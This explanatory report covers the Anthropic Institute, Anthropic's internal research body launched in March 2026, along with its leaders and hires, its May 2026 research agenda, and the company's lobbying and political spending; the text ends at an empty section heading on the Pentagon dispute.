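# The Anthropic Institute: its launch in March 2026, its people and its work

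## What is the Anthropic Institute, and what was announced in March 2026?

The Anthropic Institute is a research body inside Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic announced it on 11 March 2026. Its staff study how advanced AI affects jobs, security, the people who use it and AI research itself, and they publish findings for readers outside the company. In an advert for an analyst to join the institute, Anthropic called it an "externally-facing function within Anthropic".

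### The company behind it

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now Anthropic's chief executive and president. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models of the day. Hayden Field's March 2026 article for The Verge, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, cites court filings in which Anthropic said it had spent $10 billion on training and running models and had earned more than $5 billion in total commercial revenue.

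Anthropic was still a private company when it set up the Institute. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance under Delaware law: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to fund research that earns nothing but does not require them to.

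The Institute's subject is "powerful AI", Anthropic's term for AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts across most intellectual work. Field treats the term as essentially Anthropic's name for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads the Institute as Anthropic's head of public benefit, described such systems in a newsletter interview, *5 questions for Jack Clark* (2025), as having the intellectual capabilities of Nobel Prize winners or better. Clark expected them in late 2026 or early 2027, and gave Field much the same dates a year later.

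Claude had not reached that level in March 2026, but Anthropic said in the launch announcement that its models had discovered severe cybersecurity vulnerabilities, were taking on a wide range of real work and had begun to speed up AI development. The company had taken two years to release its first commercial model and three more to reach this point. Anthropic was describing its own product and gave no numbers, but the teams that joined the Institute have since published measurements on all these points.

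### The announcement of 11 March

Anthropic set the Institute the goal of telling the world what the company learns about the challenges of powerful AI while building it, and of working with people outside on the risks. The argument for doing so in March 2026 was one about speed. Improvements in AI compound, the company held, so the next two years would bring far more dramatic progress than the last five, and society would soon face problems that it had little time to prepare for. Anthropic put these problems as five questions, which in shortened form run as follows:

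- How will powerful AI reshape jobs and economies?
- What opportunities will it give societies to become more resilient?
- What threats will it magnify or introduce?
- What "values" do AI systems express, and how will society help companies determine which values are appropriate?
- If AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively, who in the world should know about it, and how should these systems be governed?

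Recursive self-improvement, in the last question, means an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human direction. Unlike the others, that question concerns an event that would probably happen first inside a company like Anthropic, perhaps without anyone outside knowing, so it is partly about Anthropic's own duty to disclose.

Anthropic formed the Institute mostly by combining and expanding three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI models to find the limits of what they can do. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI in practice, and the Economic Research team tracks how AI affects jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic also added two new efforts, one to forecast AI progress and the other to study how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. It hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead the legal work. Clark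 told Field of a plan for large-scale social science in which Anthropic's AI would interview users about their experience. Until then, the researchers had mostly studied conversations with Claude and spent less time asking people how those conversations affected them.

Anthropic justified doing this work inside a company by saying that the Institute has a "unique vantage point", with access to information that only the builders of frontier systems possess. It promised to report candidly on what it learned. Anthropic had long argued that safety research requires close contact with the most advanced models, and it now made a similar argument about research on AI's effects on society.

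Access to a lab clearly helps with some questions, because outsiders cannot test its unreleased models, read a commercial chatbot's usage records or see how much faster the lab's engineers now work. For other questions the advantage is slight. An economist at any university can use public statistics covering the whole economy to study what has happened to wages or how to share the gains from AI. Anthropic's inside view is also limited to one company. It can observe how people use Claude, but it knows no more than other outsiders about how they use ChatGPT.

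In the announcement, Anthropic also described the Institute as a "two-way street". Its staff would talk with workers and industries facing displacement and with communities unsure how to respond, and what they heard would influence the Institute's research and the company's conduct. Anthropic gave no procedure for this, so it is best read as an intention.

### Size and structure

The Institute started with about 30 people, according to Field and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Clark told Field that the staff would probably double every year for the foreseeable future. At that rate, it would have about 60 people in March 2027 and 240 in March 2029.

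Preparations for the Institute began some months before its launch. Clark said it had been in the works for a while, and that he had been thinking about moving into a role of this kind since November 2025. The launch came only days after Anthropic sued the US government over a Pentagon blacklisting, so the Institute could easily be mistaken for a response to that dispute.

The Institute did not receive a fixed share of Anthropic's computing power at launch. Clark told Field that, apart from what goes to pre-training, the first large stage of building a model, the company allocates computing power week by week according to "what seems most important". Clark expected no conflicts. But without a reserved share, the Institute depends on managers continuing to find its work important, and it competes for computing power with products that bring in money.

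The Institute's current size is unclear. The figure of about 30 seems to be the last Anthropic released, so outsiders can't yet check the forecast that it would double. Its leadership looks stable, since a photo caption in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) still gives Clark's title as head of public benefit on 19 November.

The Institute's structure is looser than its name implies. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's Research page listed seven teams, including the three that make up the Institute and others outside it, such as Alignment and Interpretability. The page did not list the Institute itself. Economic Research is now called Economics. Some publications appear on the Institute's section of the website and others on the teams' pages, so much of the Institute's work does not carry its name.

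The teams serve the company as well as the public. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, that team's researchers turn their findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a team that prototypes defences against the risks it finds and produces evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. Anthropic's *Economics* page explains that the Economics team funds outside research as well as doing its own.

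A small analytical staff connects these groups. According to the job advert, an analyst, paid $295,000 to $345,000, asks teams across the company how they approach the Institute's problems and writes up the findings for Anthropic's leadership and the public. The sample projects Anthropic listed include gathering experts and drawing up options for governments in case rich economies start to grow by more than 10% a year, and testing ways to use AI systems to regulate AI companies.

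### How it differs from other research bodies

Field and The Decoder both called the Institute an internal think tank. Its researchers are Anthropic employees. An independent think tank has its own board and gets its money from foundations, donors or governments, and sometimes from companies, and its scholars can publish something that hurts Anthropic without asking anyone there. In an advert for a communications lead, posted six days after the launch, Anthropic (2026) said the Institute's mission was to reduce "information asymmetries between Anthropic and the outside world", that is, to tell people things that only the company knows. In the same advert, Anthropic asked the successful candidate to keep the Institute's messages aligned with those of the company's communications and policy teams, while preserving a "distinct voice".

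Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on how people really use AI. Researchers elsewhere can rely on the analyses that labs publish, which often answer the lab's questions instead of theirs, or use public datasets, which lean towards casual use. In 2026, Anthropic had three outside research groups design their own studies. The company ran the data collection for them, and they analysed the aggregate results independently. This arrangement gives Anthropic less control over which questions get asked, but the company still holds the raw data and decides whom to admit.

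A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, answers to ministers and is publicly funded. It can compare models from several companies, which an institute inside one lab would struggle to do, and it can use the state's knowledge of threats. Its access to unreleased models has largely depended on the companies' cooperation, and its priorities can change with the government.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that checks AI labs' systems or claims from outside. In November 2026 it published an analysis of how fast Anthropic develops its AI systems, after the company invited METR's researchers to investigate, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026). An outside evaluator's judgement carries weight because its staff do not work for the company they are judging. But METR did this work at Anthropic's invitation,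 and the company could stop inviting evaluators.

Anthropic does not treat the Institute as a substitute for such checks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the Institute published, announced Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams, and their tasks would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. If the plan goes ahead, outsiders will share some of the Institute's "unique vantage point", and readers will have a way to test some of what it publishes.

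### The research agenda of May 2026

On 7 May, eight weeks after the launch, the Institute published its research agenda in Anthropic's *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026). The agenda sorts 35 topics, most of which contain several questions, into four areas.

The largest area, with twelve topics, is **economic diffusion**, which covers who adopts AI, how it affects firms, growth and jobs, and who gains. One question is how professions will train experts if AI takes over the simple tasks that paralegals and junior analysts learn from.

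**Threats and resilience** covers capabilities that can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking into computers. One question in this part of the agenda is what equivalent of the Cold War hotline between the American president and the Kremlin the world would need in an AI crisis. The line might connect a company and a state, or two companies.

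**AI systems in the wild** covers the effects of AI on the people and institutions that use it, and the behaviour of the systems themselves. One question is what happens to the way a population forms its beliefs if a large part of it consults the same few models.

The fourth area, **AI-driven R&D**, covers the use of AI in research, especially in research on AI. The Institute wants to know how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. The drill would have to test the decisions of lab leaders, company boards and governments.

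The questions from March are all recognisable here, with some changes. Threats and resilience, which were separate questions at the launch, are now one area. The question about self-improving AI now also covers research in other sciences. The two new efforts, on law and forecasting, do not have their own areas. Legal questions appear mostly in the area on AI systems in the wild, for instance whether the naval law on abandoned ships offers lessons for AI agents that run without human oversight. Forecasting comes up in various places in the document.

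Anthropic committed the Institute to publishing more detailed and more frequent data from the Economic Index, the company's recurring report on the work people use Claude for, so that the index might serve as an early warning of disruption. It also promised research on which parts of society most need investment to withstand new security risks from AI, and more detail on how far AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work, with ideas about what recursive self-improvement would imply. The agenda sets no deadlines, and "more detailed" is an easy standard to meet, but readers judging the Institute later can check whether each of these was published.

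Anthropic added that the Institute would shape the company's decisions, such as how it releases new technology. Staff from across the company helped write the agenda, as did the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board. Outsiders can also work on the questions through a funded four-month fellowship with mentors from the Institute. Anthropic calls the document a "living agenda" and invites feedback on it. The company expects to refine the questions and add new ones as evidence comes in.

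## Who leads the Institute, and who took over public policy?

Jack Clark, the co-founder responsible for that agenda, studied English literature and creative writing and worked as a journalist before joining the AI industry. When he moved to the Institute in March 2026, he handed Anthropic's public policy team to Sarah Heck. As Anthropic presented the two jobs, Clark's staff would report what the company learns, while Heck's would argue for the policies it wants.

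### Clark's route to the Institute

Clark was born in Brighton, England, and graduated from the University of East Anglia in 2009. He covered data centres and supercomputers for The Register, a British technology news site, and joined Bloomberg in 2014, according to a profile by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026). He spent two years there printing out AI research papers and plotting their results. Progress in computer vision, speech and video games followed similar exponential curves, and Clark concluded that he was watching the early days of a general-purpose technology.

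In 2015 Clark interviewed Greg Brockman, who was about to co-found OpenAI, then turned off his recorder and asked how he could work there. He joined the following year, against his editor's advice, when OpenAI was a nonprofit less than a year old. He handled strategy, communications and policy, and later became policy director. He also started Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that he still writes, and helped found Stanford University's AI Index, which tracks the field with data.

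At OpenAI, Clark worked partly on who should get access to its models. In 2019 he helped decide to release GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages for fear of misuse. In 2020, according to an Atlantic investigation cited by Huxiu, he blocked an offer by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give the rapper Kanye West private access to GPT-3. Such disputes accumulated, and Clark later said that staying would have meant spending half his time arguing. In December 2020 he, Dario Amodei and five colleagues announced that they were leaving to start what became Anthropic.

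Forbes put Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026. Most of it is presumably Anthropic stock, so he has a large financial interest in the success of the company whose effects on the world he is in charge of studying.

### Head of Public Benefit

Clark ran Anthropic's public policy for more than five years before becoming head of public benefit, a new post in which he leads the Institute. The title echoes the company's status as a public benefit corporation.

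Clark told Field that he changed roles largely because of the "pace of AI progress". He said that in 2025 he had concentrated more on policy matters, such as SB 53, than on AI research and development and other subjects he wanted to get to. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls it far weaker than SB 1047, a California bill that Anthropic publicly opposed in July 2024 and that the governor vetoed that year.

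Clark was also spending time on Washington. He told Axios for *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) that he was trying to prepare policymakers for how quickly AI would change, which he called "the hardest concept to communicate". At the Institute, he works on the evidence for much the same message.

By June 2026 the Institute also had its own lead, Marina Favaro, whose background is in security and arms control. Her entry in The Org, an online staff directory, lists earlier posts at RAND Europe, King's College London, a peace research institute and BASIC, a think tank where she managed work on how new technologies affect warfare and arms control. It describes her as a senior policy analyst at Anthropic from January 2023, so she too came to the Institute from policy work.

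Clark's title covers a company-wide role, while Favaro's covers only the Institute. Their titles suggest that she runs the Institute and he answers for it among Anthropic's founders and in public. But their roles aren't clearly divided. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, introduced Clark as the Institute's head that same month, and it is not obvious which of them has the final say on what the Institute publishes.

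### Sarah Heck and the policy team

Heck joined Anthropic as head of external affairs. She had been head of entrepreneurship at Stripe, a payments company, and before that led policy on global entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at the White House National Security Council. As head of public policy, she reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

The Information reported that Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers in 2025, which aggravated people in the Trump administration who worked on AI. Later that year, the company chose a Republican to lead its government relations, but called off the hire after further discussion and promoted Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Clark said at the time that the company would add a main contact in Washington who would report to Heck.

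In the launch announcement, Anthropic named five priorities for Heck's team:

- the safety and transparency of AI models
- protection for energy ratepayers, so that households do not pay for the power that data centres use
- investment in infrastructure
- export controls, above all on advanced chips
- "democratic leadership in AI", the aim of keeping democracies ahead in the technology

A spokesperson told Axios that the company would also keep pressing for a "clear" federal framework for regulating AI.

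News reports disagree about how fast the team grew. Field wrote, citing Anthropic, that it had tripled in size in 2025. Axios wrote on the same day that Anthropic "is tripling" the team, and Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court* repeated Axios's claim. Field's version is better supported because she gave a year and attributed the figure to the company. In its announcement, Anthropic described a growing team but did not promise to triple it. Its lobbying costs also more than doubled between the first and last quarters of 2025, which fits a team that had already expanded. Neither Field nor Axios gave a headcount.

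Anthropic had planned the Washington office since at least September 2025, well before the dispute with the Pentagon came to a head. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff there had outgrown a coworking space, and that the company intended to double their number and open an official office in 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic said the office would open that spring but didn't give an exact date.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that in August the company appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer. In October, Anthropic began hiring for a programme to advise presidential candidates of both parties before the 2028 election, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*.

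### Lobbying and political money

Companies that lobby the US government must disclose their spending every quarter. Legilist, a website that compiles these disclosures, lists Anthropic's figures through the first quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives the figure for the second.

| Quarter | Anthropic's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 |
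| April–June 2025 | $920,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $1,010,000 |
| October–December 2025 | $840,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1,560,000 |
| April–June 2026 | $1,970,000 |

Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter and Nvidia $1.25 million, both less than Anthropic. The largest technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.99 million in the quarter and Google $3.57 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

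The increase continued across the industry in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That total is not comparable with the table. It implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures above add up to $4.4 million, so the group must have counted more broadly.

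Anthropic's lobbying covers much more than its five priorities. In its disclosure for the first quarter, Anthropic (2026) listed military procurement, children's safety online, AI in health care and the budget of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, among other subjects. Its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress and the White House. In the second quarter they also contacted the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which placed export controls on Anthropic in June.

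Axios reported that the lobbyists come from both parties. But two of the three whom Anthropic newly registered in early 2026 had recently worked for Democrats: Benjamin Merkel in the Biden White House and Justin Maturo in Democratic congressional offices. The third, Anthony Cimino, had worked for the House Financial Services Committee until 2012.

Anthropic has put far more money into elections than into lobbying. By September 2026 it had given $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a group that supports regulating AI, according to Earle's New York Post report, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026). That is more than eleven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Public First Action passed $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress, as part of a $10 million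 effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Groups funded by rival AI firms, including Leading the Future, which has links to OpenAI, campaigned against Bores, and he lost to a fellow Democrat, Micah Lasher.

Two smaller sources of money are separate from the company's own funds. In April Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, a political action committee that gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, up to a legal limit of $5,000 a year each (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). According to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026), Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums) that campaigns for AI safeguards.

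Critics see self-interest in this. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that a company gains from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors, in passages that Lansing quotes, that the rules it favours would apply to Anthropic too, could raise its costs and might slow its growth. Both can be true, since a rule that costs Anthropic money may cost a smaller rival proportionally more. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Anthropic's $40 million went to the side that favours regulation.

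The suspicion grew in October, when Politico revealed that Anthropic had been quietly pitching its own AI safety bill to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing saw this as a sign that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put the company on the defensive.

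### Has the division between research and advocacy held?

In its March announcement, Anthropic separated the Institute's work from that of Public Policy, which it gave the subjects on which the company has "defined priorities and perspectives". The separation matters because research loses its value if readers suspect that someone chose the findings to suit a lobbying position. Even so, Anthropic says on the Institute's web page that the Institute's purpose is to "understand and shape" the consequences of powerful AI, not only to study them.

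The two staffs do seem to be separate when it comes to lobbying. Anthropic's first-quarter disclosure and its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter list the same seven lobbyists, and Clark is not one of them. This is weak evidence, because federal law counts people as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. Even Heck, who runs the policy team, is not among the seven.

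Clark has continued to talk about policy in public. In June he gave Reason an interview of about an hour as head of the Institute. Roughly half of it covered military uses of AI, Anthropic's "red lines" for the Pentagon, and regulation and its politics, while only about seven minutes covered recursive self-improvement. The interviewer chose the questions, and a co-founder could hardly refuse to discuss his company's fights with the government. But Clark chose his own subject in October, when he gave a lecture in Bangkok at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He called for stricter regulation of AI and, if necessary, slower development, according to Huxiu.

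Clark may well have reached these views through the Institute's research, and a researcher is free to recommend policies. But his listeners can't easily tell whether they are hearing a finding or a company position. Many will assume it is a company position, since Clark was Anthropic's chief advocate until March.

The Institute and the public policy team also work on some of the same subjects. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the Workforce Transparency Act and a bill for a commission on the "economy of the future", while the Institute's economists were studying how AI affects jobs. Anthropic did not have to disclose whether it was for or against these bills, so readers cannot tell from the filings whether the economists' results help or hurt the company's case in Congress.

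## Who was hired from outside, and what new work did they begin?

Clark, Heck and Favaro moved to their posts from other jobs at Anthropic. For the Institute's newer research, the company recruited mostly from outside, and it named three founding hires at the launch. Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist who had turned to law and democracy, was hired to build a new programme. Anton Korinek, an economist, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, joined the existing work on economics.

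### Matt Botvinick and the rule of law

Botvinick trained as a psychiatrist, then earned a doctorate in the neural basis of cognition, according to *Matthew Botvinick*, a profile by the American civic education nonprofit iCivics. He taught at the University of Pennsylvania and Princeton before joining Google DeepMind in 2016, where he became senior director of research and advised on policy. He was a resident fellow at Yale Law School when Anthropic hired him.

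None of his listed degrees is in law, but he is recruiting people with law degrees. In its advert for a *Member of Staff, AI & Rule of Law* on his team, Anthropic asks for an advanced degree in law, political science or a related field, or for long experience in senior government posts. The pay is the same as for the Institute's analysts.

The rule of law is the principle that the law binds everyone, including the government, and that independent courts apply it. Anthropic expects powerful AI to put pressure on courts, legislatures, elections and oversight bodies, and wants the team to do for democratic institutions what its economists have done for jobs. The advert gives no examples, but two are easy to imagine. Software that drafts a lawsuit in minutes could overwhelm a court staffed for the slower pace of human lawyers. Oversight also depends partly on officials who refuse or report unlawful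 orders, and a government would lose that check if it replaced them with obedient AI systems.

Anthropic lists four kinds of work for the team:

- testing whether AI models behave consistently with constitutional norms and due process
- finding the places where AI makes democratic institutions vulnerable, and proposing technical or legal protection
- mapping unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable for what an AI system does
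- developing or identifying uses of AI that would help citizens, legislators or judges

The first of these needs a lab most. Testing an unreleased model and getting its developers to fix the problems found requires working with the company, whereas any law professor can write about liability from outside it.

The legal questions in the May agenda are mainly about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might keep trading or sending messages after the person who started it loses interest or the company running it closes. Anthropic suggested that naval law on abandoned ships might be relevant, without explaining how. In maritime law, an owner generally keeps title to a ship whose crew has deserted it. A stranger who rescues the ship earns a reward but not ownership, and a court can seize the ship to satisfy claims even when the owner is far away. Comparable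 rules for agents might keep the owner responsible, pay whoever safely shuts down an abandoned agent, and let courts seize the money or computing accounts it controls.

The comparison has limits, because a ship is a single object, usually with a name and a port of registry, while anyone with the necessary files can copy an agent many times, and the agent may carry no record of who started it. The agenda also includes the question of whether agents can have a unique identity that they reliably give, even when no human directly controls them. Anthropic also wants to know which existing laws apply to agents but shouldn't.

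The main publication from this side of the Institute is Botvinick's book *AI and Political Freedom* (2026), which Princeton University Press scheduled for 6 October. It describes several ways AI could help a leader with authoritarian aims. Mass unemployment could make voters more receptive to such a leader, a security crisis could give a government an excuse to abuse emergency powers, and the use of AI in intelligence work could lead to surveillance of political opponents. Botvinick proposes strengthening existing institutions and eventually giving citizens a larger part in governing.

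Botvinick probably wrote much of the book before or soon after he joined Anthropic, since academic presses usually take many months to produce one. It doesn't report the team's findings, and his argument relies partly on predictions about jobs that the Institute's economists are still investigating.

At least one legal scholar with similar interests, Alan Z. Rozenshtein, has since come to Anthropic. His profile at LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, on leave from the University of Minnesota. His subjects include the relationship between AI and executive power. The profile doesn't connect him with Botvinick's team.

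### Anton Korinek and the economics of full automation

Korinek was less of an outsider than the other two, since by June 2025 he was one of ten members of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*). Part of his role there was to give the company feedback on its assessments of AI's economic impact. He is a professor at the University of Virginia, where he founded a research group on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Anthropic hired him, on leave from the university, to lead a study of how such AI could change "the very nature of economic activity".

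*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an earlier academic paper by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, gives a good idea of what that means. It divides human work into tasks, ranks them by complexity, and models how wages change as machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. In the model, automation crowds workers into the tasks that remain, which pushes their pay down. But the economy also accumulates capital, such as machines and buildings, which makes the remaining workers more productive and pushes their pay up.

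If automation is slow enough, capital keeps pace and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of what humans can do, wages collapse when machines reach it. Wages may start to fall before then if a wave of automation displaces workers faster than investment can create jobs for them.

An example shows why full automation is different. Suppose a translator charges $40 an hour and a machine does equally good work for $2. Clients will no longer pay the translator much more than $2, but she can move to a job that machines can't do, which may even pay better than before because the economy has grown. Once machines can do every job, she has nowhere to move, and no job will pay her much more than a machine costs. The economy could be growing very fast, but its income would go mainly to people who own the machines or things that machines can't produce, such as land.

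One objection is that customers sometimes care who does the work. Parents may insist on a human teacher, and a country may require a human judge to pass sentence. Wages for such jobs could hold up, though there may not be enough of these jobs for everyone. The model also can't predict when, or whether, full automation will come.

Falling wages do not have to mean poverty. Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2019 that even if machines came to dominate human labour, governments could, under plausible conditions, tax some of the gains from a richer economy and compensate the workers who lost out. Whether governments would do so depends on politics, and the owners of the machines might have enough influence to prevent it.

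Anthropic has been hiring economists to do more work of this kind. In March 2026 it advertised for someone to build models of the whole economy and tools for reasoning about changes with no historical precedent (*Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*). In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the economy but did not say which was most likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

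### Zoë Hitzig and the advertisements in ChatGPT

Hitzig, a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows, spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how the company built and priced its models. She also worked on research into how people use ChatGPT. She was still presenting that research in April 2026, as an Anthropic researcher, in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). According to the series, a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT at least weekly three years after its launch.

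She resigned on 9 February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. Anthropic announced her hiring 30 days later.

Hitzig gave her reasons in an essay for The New York Times, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She worried that advertisements drawing on people's conversations with ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She did not object to advertising as such, since AI is expensive to run and advertising can pay for free access.

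OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first version to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would, because advertising revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override the rules. She pointed to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes but later abandoned the votes.

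Hitzig proposed several alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge to fund access for everyone else, much as American telecoms companies pay towards rural phone service. A company that did run advertisements could give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding power over the use of personal data. A trust or cooperative could instead hold the data, with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

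She did not present Anthropic as the solution. She was not very impressed by its promise never to put advertisements in Claude, because Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and Anthropic made its money differently. Her main argument, that a company's principles need a binding structure to survive commercial pressure, also applies to the advertising promise made by Anthropic, her new employer.

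Her job at Anthropic is to connect the company's economic research to the training and development of its models. Economists usually study a technology after its release, but at a lab they can, in principle, influence it during training. If they found, for example, that junior programmers learn less when Claude writes all their code, the developers could train Claude to explain more and leave some of the work to the user.

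Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, described a similar aim at a Harvard forum in September, though his remarks quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) don't mention Hitzig. His team wants to find out whether Anthropic can put "directed technical change" into practice by steering innovation towards helping workers instead of replacing them. McCrory said he didn't know whether it was possible. One difficulty is that some customers buy AI in order to employ fewer people, and they could switch to a competitor whose models do the whole job.

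### Forecasters, analysts and fellows

Much less is known about the forecasting effort. At the launch, Anthropic briefly described it as work on "forecasting AI progress" and did not name a leader. Related work may be happening elsewhere in the company. A listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertises a research scientist job on an Anthropic team called Takeoff Intel, with pay of $350,000 to $850,000. The scientist would measure recursive self-improvement in frontier AI systems. In the field, "takeoff" means a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress. The team's subject overlaps with the Institute's, but the team may well be separate.

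Anthropic asked that candidates for the analyst jobs have at least seven years' experience in technical policy research, think tanks or similar work. They had to be able to read technical papers, question the people who wrote them and explain the results accurately to others, but they did not need to be machine learning researchers. An analyst might, for example, ask Anthropic's customers how AI has changed their organisations and turn the answers into lessons for other companies.

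Some of this work can take the form of demonstrations rather than reports. Anthropic gave analysts some of its own as examples to follow, including Golden Gate Claude, a version of the AI altered so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Demonstrations like these reach people who would never read a paper, but a memorable one can make a behaviour look more common than it is.

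The fellowship lasts four months, takes applicants in cohorts, and brings in people who don't want or can't get a permanent job. Four months is long enough to analyse data Anthropic already has, but too short to follow what happens to workers after their employer adopts AI.

Chad Jones of Stanford University is the best-known of the economists who joined later. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports his move. He had joined Anthropic by July, when he was also named to a Federal Reserve task force on AI. Anthropic said he would serve on it as an independent expert. Like Korinek, he is on leave from his university, so either could return to academic life without a public break with the company.

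### Why an AI lab hires lawyers and economists

Engineers can measure what a model does in a test, but they can't tell from the result whether a law firm will stop hiring trainees or whether a court should accept evidence that an AI agent produced. Data on how people use a chatbot is only partly useful for such questions. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI for a time, told Tiku that usage data will not show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, and that to learn this, one has to watch a company redesign its entire workflow. Economists and social scientists know how to study companies in this way, and lawyers know what the law already requires of companies.

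Labs also gain influence from these hires. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation studying how AI affects workers, said lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data on jobs. They are likely to listen to a company that supplies the data under a respected professor's name. Anthropic's rivals have the same incentive to hire academics. Google recently hired Alexander Imas from the University of Chicago, and OpenAI's chief economist is on leave from Duke University.

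Kinder expected the new recruits to push their employers to release more data. She also warned that the public would lose something if the recruits could no longer speak freely, because few experts know the technology well and have the public's trust. Brad Carson, who chairs a super PAC that Anthropic helps fund, said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so his account isn't evidence against Anthropic in particular, but it bears on whether any company's staff can be independent.

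Anthropic does not seem to have published results from the legal tests of its models that Botvinick's team planned, or a track record for its forecasters. It also has not identified a change in Claude's training that came from Hitzig's work. Such a change would be the clearest sign that hiring social scientists affects Claude as well as the company's publications, and Anthropic could describe one without revealing much about how it trains its models.

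## How did the fight with the Pentagon bear on the launch?

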